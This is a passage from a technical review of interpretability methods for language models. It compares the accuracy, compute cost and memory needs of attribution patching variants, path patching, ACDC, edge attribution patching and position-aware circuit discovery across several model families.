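Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to warn of bad estimates. Their reliability score is

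R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∂m/∂a|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the AtP estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate itself. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of them. This caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad.

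### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of AtP's error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. They tested this on neurons by comparing two second derivatives with respect to a neuron's input z: that of the output metric, which depends on the whole network, and f″(z), which depends only on the neuron's activation function f. The first was 2 to 66 times larger across three models, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting AtP with f″ alone produced errors above 750 per cent. They conclude that AtP* and similar repairs can't remove the main error because these repairs use only local information.

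The comparison is weaker than it looks. If u = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²m/dz² = m″(u) · f′(z)² + m′(u) · f″(z)

The activation function's curvature, f″, affects the metric only when multiplied by m′(u), the metric's sensitivity to the neuron. f″ alone is on a different scale, so neither the gap nor the 750 per cent measures how much error the activation function causes.

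In models with GeLU neurons, patching a neuron just before its activation function has exactly the same effect as patching it just after. In their tests on Pythia-2.8B, AtP's median error was 35.4 per cent before the function and 6.2 per cent after it. Most of the error on the neuron's input therefore comes from its own activation function, and a researcher can avoid it by patching the output. The explanation that error arises downstream fits attention heads better, because no non-linear function is applied at a head's output.

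In a direct comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, the error on attention heads was 4.4 per cent for AtP, 2.9 per cent for AtP* and 1.0 per cent for the HVP correction. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP* from its description. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's activation region changes, which doesn't match the repeated backward passes of the original. They also tested head outputs, which come after the head's softmax, whereas the query–key fix is for queries and keys. The result suggests that AtP* leaves some curvature in later layers uncorrected, but it provides little evidence about the nodes that AtP* was designed to repair.

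### Accuracy on five model families

The main experiments cover GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a sentence about a war with a year later than the year the war began. The corrupted prompt swaps the names for IOI and replaces the token at position 3 with a random one for the other two tasks.

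The strongest baseline is integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient over S points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by δ. Zhang and Wang apply it to one head at a time, keeping the other heads at their clean values. As S grows, the result should approach the exact patching effect, because integrating a derivative along a path gives the total change.

The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

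| Model and task | AtP | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
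| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

The 82 per cent reduction in error is for Llama on IOI; on factual completion, the same model's error fell by only 8 per cent. For Pythia-410M on IOI, where the activation changes were too large for one expansion, a single step more than doubled the error.

In the factual results for Gemma-2-2B, five-step HVP and IG agree with each other to within 0.1 points, but both are about 40 points away from the exact effect, which they should approach. Smaller steps seem unlikely to close that gap. It may be because the derivatives and the exact patches don't describe quite the same intervention.

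Zhang and Wang also report that five-step HVP beat 35-point IG on the Pythia-410M IOI task with 3.5 times less compute, scoring 18.03 against 18.47 (lower is better). Ten-point IG, which they count as equal in compute to five-step HVP, did better than both, at 17.26. At equal compute, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did better on the other two.

Better estimates changed which heads a researcher would select. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the overlap with the true top five heads rose from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent. On IOI, AtP ranked a head that detects repeated names 27th when its true rank was 7th, and a single HVP moved it to 12th. The ranking as a whole hardly changed, so the correction mostly helps with heads near the cut-off. In a separate test of circuit faithfulness, five-step HVP beat two gradient methods for edges in five of six settings.

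### One computation for all components, or one for each

By Zhang and Wang's count, five-step HVP and ten-point IG both need ten backward passes per head and prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so either method would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Yet they call IG infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task, even though they ran five-step HVP on the same models.

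Their explanation is that two backward passes can serve every component at once. The software moves all the components together, computes a single HVP, and reads off each component's share. For component i, that share is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The correction for patching component i alone should include only the first term, and Zhang and Wang's error guarantee uses only that term. The sum contains interactions with every other component, which don't occur when those components stay at their clean values.

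These interactions are large. Zhang and colleagues measured them for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, dividing the root of the summed squares of a head's interactions by its own second-order term. The median ratio was 5.8 in a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152. Giving the changes random signs and averaging over many HVPs cancels the interactions, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of HVPs. Reducing the ratio from 77 to 1 takes about 6,000 HVPs, more than the 1,152 needed to compute each head's term separately. Splitting heads by position would add interacting parts and probably make a shared HVP even less useful.

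The reported run times suggest that Zhang and Wang used both procedures. For GPT-2, correcting all components took 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 for AtP, which is consistent with a shared HVP. On the largest models, one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Even if the shortest run covered 200 prompts, the most for any task on those models, it took 43 seconds per prompt, far too long for three passes over a dozen tokens. Separate HVPs for 1,024 heads would take about 133 seconds at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B. The edge scores in the circuit test came from what the paper calls exact isolated-edge computations. The accuracy on large models and the low overhead on small ones therefore probably come from different procedures.

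If each node needs its own HVP, the cost is again linear in the number of nodes. One HVP takes a forward pass and two backward passes, or about five forward passes' worth of compute. Correcting all S × T nodes then costs

5 × S × T × C(T) ≈ 10SPT² + 20SLdT³

This is five times the compute of the sweep that AtP was meant to replace, and the result is still an approximation. For Chinchilla's neurons on 1,024 tokens, it comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. One-head-at-a-time IG with ten points likewise takes about 30 forward passes' worth of compute to approximate an effect that one forward pass measures exactly.

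When timed on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the HVPs ran one by one. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, using the same prompt groups and error measure as the AtP* comparison in the previous section. The methods in the first four rows correct or measure 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer individually. Each cell gives the total error and the seconds per layer.

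| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVP, one step | 1.32%, 18.7 s | 1.76%, 18.7 s | 1.03%, 18.8 s |
| HVP, five steps | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| IG, eight points | 1.31%, 147 s | 1.76%, 147 s | 0.92%, 146 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

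Five-step HVP on 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the whole layer. IG and multi-step HVP times also rise at similar rates, so there is little reason to call only one of them feasible on a large model.

### Correcting only the flagged nodes

Zhang and Wang recommend running AtP on everything, then correcting only the nodes with high reliability scores. On IOI in GPT-2, they report 97 per cent of the benefit for 28 per cent of the computation with a threshold of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the procedure flagged 7 to 19 per cent of components in three other models and reduced the median error by 10 to 30 per cent.

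These savings leave out the compute needed to flag nodes. The reliability score contains δᵀHδ, so computing it for a node also gives the one-step correction. Limiting the correction to flagged nodes therefore saves compute only in the multi-step version. If 19 per cent of nodes are flagged, that version needs one HVP for every node and four more for each flagged node, an average of 1.76 per node instead of 5. The total still grows with S × T.

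A warning signal that takes less compute would remove the need to score every node, but it would also remove most of the reason to use the HVP, because each short-listed node can be patched exactly in one forward pass, with no error.

### Attention memory on long prompts

Zhang and Wang give example prompts but no token counts. Their IOI example has about 14 tokens and their Greater-Than example about 12, so the experiments don't test how much memory second derivatives need on long prompts.

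That memory can be estimated from the attention computation. For every head, the second backward pass needs the T × T attention weights and the gradients with respect to them. At 4 bytes per number, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need about 8,192 × T² bytes. This is 1.6 megabytes for 14 tokens, 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens and 819 gigabytes for 10,000. Zhang and Wang used L40S graphics cards, which have 48 gigabytes of memory each. The attention weights and gradients would fill one card at about 2,400 tokens, even without the model's parameters.

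Fused attention software avoids this in ordinary passes by recomputing the weights in small blocks, but common versions don't support second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues computed their derivatives with ordinary "eager" attention, which builds the full matrices. Recomputing one layer at a time would use less memory but take longer. Exact patching needs no gradients, so it can use the fused software, which gives it a further advantage on long prompts.

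### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch and colleagues keep the single backward pass but change what it propagates. Their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), starts from the direction in the final residual stream that raises the answer token's logit. It propagates this direction back through the layers, holding activations at their forward-pass values. This gives an estimate, at each layer and position, of the direction that would raise that logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the estimated direction.

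LTP differs from an ordinary gradient in two main ways. In an MLP's gate, it replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In attention, it weights the path through the values by one half and the paths through the queries and keys by one quarter each. Because these weights sum to one, the direction doesn't grow out of control over many layers. LTP also doesn't need a corrupted prompt.

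The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass, or about 3 × C(T). Jantsch and colleagues describe this as O(1) in the number of components, though the compute still grows with prompt length, as AtP's does. In their timing comparison with exact patching, LTP took 4.98 seconds on Known 1000 and 129 seconds on SQuAD. They warn that storing the activations takes a lot of memory on very long contexts.

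LTP agreed fairly well with exact patching on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation over all 1,024 heads was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. They made this comparison only on short prompts. On SQuAD, they tested how well LTP ranks input tokens, so LTP's accuracy for heads and neurons on longer prompts remains unknown.

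In the recovery test on Known 1000, LTP scored 123.5 and AtP 81.4. A score above 100 means the restored components gave the right token more probability than the full model did. That may be useful for finding components that promote an answer, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. LTP follows only the answer's logit and, as its authors acknowledge, misses mechanisms that suppress tokens.

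Without a corrupted prompt, a high score can also reflect something the component does on every prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a different backward method of this kind on GPT-2 small. Components in the lowest layer received high credit on every prompt, with or without the IOI task. On matched prompts without the task, known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on IOI prompts, while the lowest layer barely changed.

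### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps AtP's formula and its three passes but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. To compute these coefficients, the backward pass treats attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the non-linear part of each activation function as constants. The cost grows with prompt length exactly as AtP's does.

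The researchers compared AtP and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. RelP did better throughout, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where AtP is weakest. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for AtP and 0.956 for RelP. In a separate test on sparse features in Pythia-70M, RelP used less compute than IG to find circuits that were about as faithful.

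RelP holds the attention weights constant, so no signal reaches the queries and keys and RelP can't estimate the effect of patching them. It also misses any effect that another node has by changing where a head attends. The IOI prompts have about 15 tokens, so results on them don't show whether such effects matter more when a head can attend to thousands of positions.

### Guided-AP

Zhang and colleagues propose Guided-AP, which uses a small number of exact patches to improve the estimates it doesn't check. In their main setting, it patches 256 neurons per layer. It picks 64 of these at random from across the range of AtP estimates, measures their errors, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates.

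A single shift can help because AtP's errors on a prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the Gemma-2-9B cases, at least three-quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign. Compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B.

A second version uses earlier prompts to estimate each attention head's typical error, then corrects the average effects on new prompts. This cut the error in those averages by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion, but raised it by 52 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, where the correction helped, it saves enough computation to offset the initial measurements after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

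With a fixed budget, the number of passes doesn't depend on prompt length. For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens, 256 patches in each of 80 layers would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 130,000 times fewer than the full sweep. The accuracy of the median depends mainly on sample size, so adding nodes need not reduce it. But as nodes are added, the 192 checks would cover a smaller share of the large errors. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the advantage over checking alone fell from 22.7 per cent with 1,024 neurons to 17.4 per cent with 14,336. Splitting Chinchilla's neurons by position would give 34 million nodes per layer, about 1,300 times as many as the largest set in these experiments.

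## Testing connections instead of components: path patching, ACDC and edge attribution patching

Patching a component measures its total effect on the output but doesn't show which later components pass that effect on. Finding a circuit means finding these connections too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call circuit discovery the leading task of mechanistic interpretability. It also takes a lot of compute, because a model has far more connections than components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs but about 32,000 edges, without counting each token position separately. With separate positions, the number of edges grows in proportion to the prompt length T on short prompts and to T² on long ones, and testing each edge exactly takes a forward pass.

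Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these tests with three runs of the model. Its estimates for single edges are poor, but it does well at recovering circuits that researchers found by hand. However, a circuit can closely match one found by hand and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

### One sender and one receiver

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the last position, a "name mover" head in layer 9 attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output. An "S-inhibition" head in layer 8 attends to the second "John" and steers the name mover away from that name. To test whether the S-inhibition head (the sender) acts on the name mover (the receiver) through its query, the researcher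 needs a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names and four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Record the query that the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's query with the recorded one. Recompute everything after it and measure the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

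Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Replacing only the query in step 4 blocks the sender's other effects on the output. The result is the effect of one connection, although it includes routes through MLPs because the method recomputes them.

Wang and colleagues averaged such effects over more than 200 prompt pairs and found four heads that strongly influenced the name movers' queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

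The results of steps 1 and 2 can be reused for every connection. Step 3 needs only one run per sender, because that run can record the inputs of all receivers. Only step 4 needs a separate run for each pair of sender and receiver, so an exhaustive search takes about one forward pass per edge.

Wang and colleagues avoided an exhaustive search by working backwards from the output. The logits depend directly only on the residual stream at the last position, so the first stage tests 144 heads at one position, however long the prompt is. The name movers' queries come from that position too. Prompt length matters only when a head reads keys and values from earlier positions, and Wang and colleagues used attention weights to choose which of those to test. The S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John", so they next tested senders at that token. This shortcut would work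 equally well on a long prompt if attention were as concentrated, but it could miss an effect spread across many positions.

### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They copy the shared parts of the computation so that each path has its own input. The paths the researcher hypothesizes are important then receive the clean prompt, and all others receive the corrupted one.

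A transformer has too many paths to test each one separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip attention or pass through one of 12 heads, then skip the MLP or pass through it. With 26 choices per layer, there are 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 layers, even before separating them by position or by query, key and value inputs.

The method is therefore a way to check hypotheses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to study induction, in which a model repeats a continuation it saw earlier in the text. They tested a two-layer model without MLPs on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100 per cent means that the chosen paths give the same loss as the full model on every example, and 0 per cent is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. Their initial hypothesis explained 28.2 per cent, and a revised one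 that let more first-layer heads contribute explained 48.6 per cent. These texts are much longer than an IOI prompt, but the extra length doesn't require more runs, because the hypotheses describe positions by their role, such as the token after an earlier match. The number of runs depends on how many hypotheses the researcher tests.

### Counting the edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,923 edges, without separate nodes for each token position. The senders are the token embedding, the heads and the MLPs. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and every earlier sender connects to all three. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The remaining 432 link each head's three inputs to the head itself.

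Now separate the positions. Components exchange information through the residual stream at a single position, so the E = 32,491 edges repeat at each of T positions. Only attention crosses between positions. A head at position t reads a key and a value from each of the t positions up to and including its own, which makes 2t links. Summing over all positions gives T(T + 1), or about T², links per head. With H heads, the total is

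edges ≈ E × T + H × T²

The table applies this to GPT-2 small, where the nodes are the embedding, heads and MLPs at each position. The last row gives the number of possible pairs of nodes.

| | 15 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,355 | 157,000 |
| Edges within a position | 487,000 | 32.5 million |
| Attention links | 32,400 | 144 million |
| All edges | 520,000 | 176 million |
| All pairs of nodes | 2.8 million | 12.3 billion |

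The two kinds of edge are equally numerous when T = E/H, which is about 226 tokens for GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 39.7 million edges per position and 5,120 heads, so its attention links become the majority only at about 7,700 tokens. In large models, the edge count grows roughly linearly up to longer prompts, but there are many more edges per position. Chinchilla has 46 billion edges at 1,024 tokens, even when the sites are whole heads and MLPs. Testing each with a forward pass would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12 times the compute used to train the model.

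As with nodes, the compute for a sweep grows faster than the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, lengthening the prompt from 500 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the sweep's compute by about seven. On extremely long prompts, the number of edges and the compute per pass both grow as T², so doubling the length multiplies the sweep's compute by 16.

These figures assume that keys and values are treated as separate steps. If edges instead ran directly from a sender at one position to a head's output at another, most of the 32,491 edges would need a copy for every pair of positions, and GPT-2 small would have about 10 billion edges at 1,000 tokens.

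### Patching pairs of nodes

Another way to look for connections is to patch two nodes together and compare the result with patching one alone. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) defines the influence of node u on node v as the effect of restoring both minus the effect of restoring u alone. This difference doesn't isolate a direct connection, since u can still affect the output through other nodes. The method also tests pairs of nodes regardless of the model's wiring, so the number of tests grows as (S × T)².

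Their sites are the residual stream at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. With 10 positions, this gives 120 nodes and 7,140 pairs, and each pair needs its own forward pass for every prompt. A 1,000-token prompt would give 12,000 nodes and 72 million pairs. For long prompts, pairs and edges both grow as T², but the coefficient for edges is much smaller because most pairs of nodes have no direct connection.

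Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri considered it feasible to test all 7,140 pairs on 100 prompts, but left that for later. Instead, they used correlations between single-node effects to choose 50 promising pairs, then tested those on new prompts. The average influence of u on v's activation was 0.373 for these pairs and 0.122 for 50 random ones. But restoring u as well as v had an average extra effect on the output of only 0.018 for the chosen pairs, against 0.073 for the random pairs, with large variation. The screening was good at finding nodes that affect each other, but there is little sign that it found the connections that matter for the answer.

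### ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues propose, automates the backward search. It starts with the full graph and visits the nodes from the output to the input. At each node, it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and keep all previously removed edges corrupted.
2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
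3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, and each test takes one forward pass over the set of prompts. The number of passes grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes, because a graph of n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 one-way connections, and separate query, key and value inputs multiply that by no more than three. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* wrongly describes this growth as exponential. The number of paths does grow exponentially, but Conmy and colleagues explain that ACDC avoids this problem by searching over edges.

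Quadratic growth is still a serious obstacle. One IOI run with 50 prompts took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. It didn't split heads into queries, keys and values, so the graph had only 11,611 edges. If the run tested them all, each took about 41 milliseconds. At that rate, testing the 176 million edges of the 1,000-token graph would take 84 days, even if a pass over 1,000 tokens took no longer than a pass over 15.

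For this reason, Conmy and colleagues usually didn't split the computational graph by token position. In the docstring task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function from a prompt of several lines of code, and splitting the graph by position would have made the experiments much slower. Without the split, ACDC couldn't distinguish two roles that one head plays at different positions, which an earlier manual analysis had separated.

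ACDC found much of what researchers had found by hand. On Greater-Than, it selected 68 edges in GPT-2 small, all of them in the hand-found circuit. On IOI, it selected nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. But it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit unless the threshold was very small, and then it also included many heads outside the hand-found circuit.

Redundancy causes a different kind of error. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting the edge from the first head tested leaves the output unchanged, so ACDC removes that edge. The edge from the other head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit then contains only one of two equally important heads, and the order of testing determines which. Real models have similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell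 by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated.

### Edge attribution patching

EAP applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, write z for the sender's clean output, z′ for its corrupted output, and g for the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. The score is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · g

The change z′ − z is the same for every edge that leaves u, and the gradient g is the same for every edge that enters v. The three runs that AtP uses for nodes are therefore enough to score all the edges. A researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

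Scoring the edges adds 2dET operations, because each edge needs a dot product of length d at each position. This is less than a third of a forward pass for GPT-2 small, but about 4.6 forward passes for Chinchilla, where it more than doubles the compute for the three runs. The scoring work grows in proportion to T. Scoring the attention links separately would add work proportional to T², as attention itself does.

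EAP normally sums an edge's scores over all positions, so a positive effect at one position can cancel a negative one at another. Some researchers use position-aware scores to avoid this.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared in 2023 how well EAP and ACDC recovered the edges of circuits found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. It used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every circuit edge ranks above every edge outside the circuit and about 0.5 for a random ranking. EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the other.

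ACDC's results depend heavily on the metric it uses, which makes it an uneven baseline. In Conmy and colleagues' own tests on Greater-Than, its area under the curve was 0.853 with KL divergence but 0.461 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years.

### Good recovery from bad estimates

EAP agreed only weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27) on the docstring task. The researchers didn't make this comparison on the other two tasks because exactly patching every edge in GPT-2 small took too much compute.

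They also report that the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and conclude that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow, because the shallow slope mostly reflects the weak correlation between the two sets of scores. A fitted line's slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02 and the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. EAP did overestimate several outlying edges. Moving each of them gradually to its corrupted value produced a curve that flattened out, while the tangent at the start kept rising.

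A method can recover circuits despite such errors because recovery only requires important edges to rank above unimportant ones. For example, a graph might have 1,000 edges, of which five have true effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the rest have none. If the estimates for the five are 0.3, 1.2, 0.2, −0.9 and 0.15, and zero for the others, R² is only 0.21 and one estimate has the wrong sign. But ranking by absolute value still puts all five at the top, so recovery is perfect. The IOI scores have a similar pattern, as only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had estimates larger than 0.25 in absolute value.

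The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues turned this description into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next. Many of these edges may have almost no effect, so a method that measured every effect exactly could still score badly against the list.

On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better recovery than EAP alone. This combination runs exact tests only on a short list of edges, much like verification for nodes. But it can't restore an edge that EAP wrongly discarded, and Conmy and colleagues note that gradient estimates are no better than ACDC at finding redundant inputs.

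### EAP-IG

EAP fails when the gradient is zero. This is always the case for KL divergence measured from the clean run, because the divergence is at its minimum there and small changes in any activation have no first-order effect. EAP therefore needs another metric, such as the logit difference. Saturation can also make individual gradients nearly zero. According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, the resulting circuits often lack important intermediate nodes.

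*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and uses the average gradient in place of g. The gradient of KL divergence is no longer zero on the blended inputs.

With m blends, EAP-IG takes about as much compute as 2 + 3m forward passes, or 17 with five blends, compared with 4 for EAP. This number doesn't depend on the prompt's length or the number of edges, because each backward pass provides gradients for all edges at once. But blending the inputs changes every component together, whereas exact patching changes one edge and keeps the rest of the input clean. Adding more blends therefore doesn't make the score converge on the exact effect, although it should when integrated gradients change one head at a time.

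### Matching a circuit and reproducing the behaviour

The docstring results show how far recovery and circuit faithfulness can diverge. ACDC's area under the curve was 0.982 on this task, its best result across the three tasks. Conmy and colleagues also ran several circuits with all other edges corrupted. In the table, a positive logit difference means the model prefers the correct variable name on average.

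| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC using logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the hand-found one, and on average both score a wrong name above the correct one. The larger circuits contain many edges that count as mistakes in the recovery test, but they reproduce the behaviour much better. The researchers who found the original circuit had no software for testing individual edges, so they had never checked this edge-level version.

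A circuit can score well on faithfulness while leaving out mechanisms that the model uses. Wang and colleagues' full IOI circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, came even closer to the model's score. But when the researchers disabled the same heads in the simpler circuit and in the model, the results differed far more than they did for the full circuit.

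Zhang and Wang's circuit test of their second-order correction suggests that more accurate edge estimates help. Checking a circuit's faithfulness takes far less compute than measuring the effect of every edge, because one run per prompt can corrupt everything outside the circuit at once. Conmy and colleagues did this on 300-token texts, but in a two-layer model with only 305 edges, which were not separated by token position.

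## Reducing the number of positions: pooling, spans, windows and sampling

A long prompt multiplies the number of nodes and edges, so one way to reduce the work is to stop treating every position separately. The simplest way is to sum each component's scores over the whole prompt, but then opposite effects cancel, and small effects at many positions can outrank a large effect at one. Grouping tokens into labelled spans keeps more detail. Random sampling can find a few important nodes among billions, and the number of passes hardly depends on prompt length as long as the other nodes have almost no effect. Cutting the prompt into windows saves memory and computation but ignores connections between distant tokens.

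### What summing over positions hides

The table shows three edges on a two-token prompt, with scores that *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate the problem.

| Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum | Largest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

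Ranking the edges by the sum of their scores gives the order C, B, A, while ranking them by their largest single score gives A, B, C. Edge A drops to last under the sum because its two effects cancel, and edge C overtakes B because it has a moderate score twice. If C is added to the circuit, it is added at every position, so a head that matters at one token is credited at all of them.

Adding up absolute values prevents the cancellation, but C still ranks above B, and this second problem gets worse as the prompt gets longer. An edge with a score of 0.01 at every position totals 0.15 on 15 tokens and 10 on 1,000. On the longer prompt, it outranks an edge with a score of 1 at the token that decides the answer.

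Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using scores from edge attribution patching (EAP). They ranked the edges twice, once taking absolute values before summing over positions and once after. The two lists of the top 1 per cent of edges differed in 17.1 per cent of their entries, while lists made with the same method from different subsets of the data differed in 3.9 per cent. Replacing the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value changed 17.5 per cent of the entries, against 3.6 per cent for the same kind of control. EAP's estimates for single edges are often poor, so the true effects may cancel more or less than this.

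### Scoring the links between positions

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). Within each position, it scores edges as EAP does, but it doesn't sum the scores across positions. It also scores the links through which attention heads carry information between positions, which EAP leaves out.

For a head at position t, write wⱼ for its attention weight on position j, vⱼ for the value there, and W for the matrix that turns the weighted average of the values into the head's output z. PEAP computes a corrupted output z′ for each of three links from position j:

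- For the value link, it replaces vⱼ with the value from the corrupted prompt and keeps the weights. The output changes by wⱼW(v′ⱼ − vⱼ).
- For the key link, it replaces the key at j, recalculates the score between t and j, and redoes the softmax. It then averages the clean values with the new weights.
- For the query link, it uses the corrupted query at t, but only for the score with position j. All other scores keep the clean query.

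The score of the link is then

(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

where m is the output metric. PEAP thus calculates the softmax exactly and applies the gradient only after the head's output, much like the query–key fix in AtP*. In fact, the key score equals the contribution of one query to the AtP* estimate, before AtP* adds up the queries. The shortcut formula from AtP* therefore works here too, and scoring all of a head's links takes work proportional to T², as attention itself does. The number of passes through the model stays constant.

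A high PEAP score on a single query link doesn't prove that the query matters, because PEAP changes one attention score at a time. A corrupted query normally changes all of a head's attention scores together. If it raises them all by the same amount, the softmax gives the same weights as before, so patching the query does nothing. Yet each link on its own appears to shift attention. With two positions of equal weight and a rise of 1 in both scores, each link alone would move a weight from 0.50 to 0.73.

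Storage also becomes a problem on long prompts. At 4 bytes per edge score, the 176 million edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 tokens take 0.7 gigabytes, but Chinchilla's 46 billion edges on 1,024 tokens take about 184 gigabytes.

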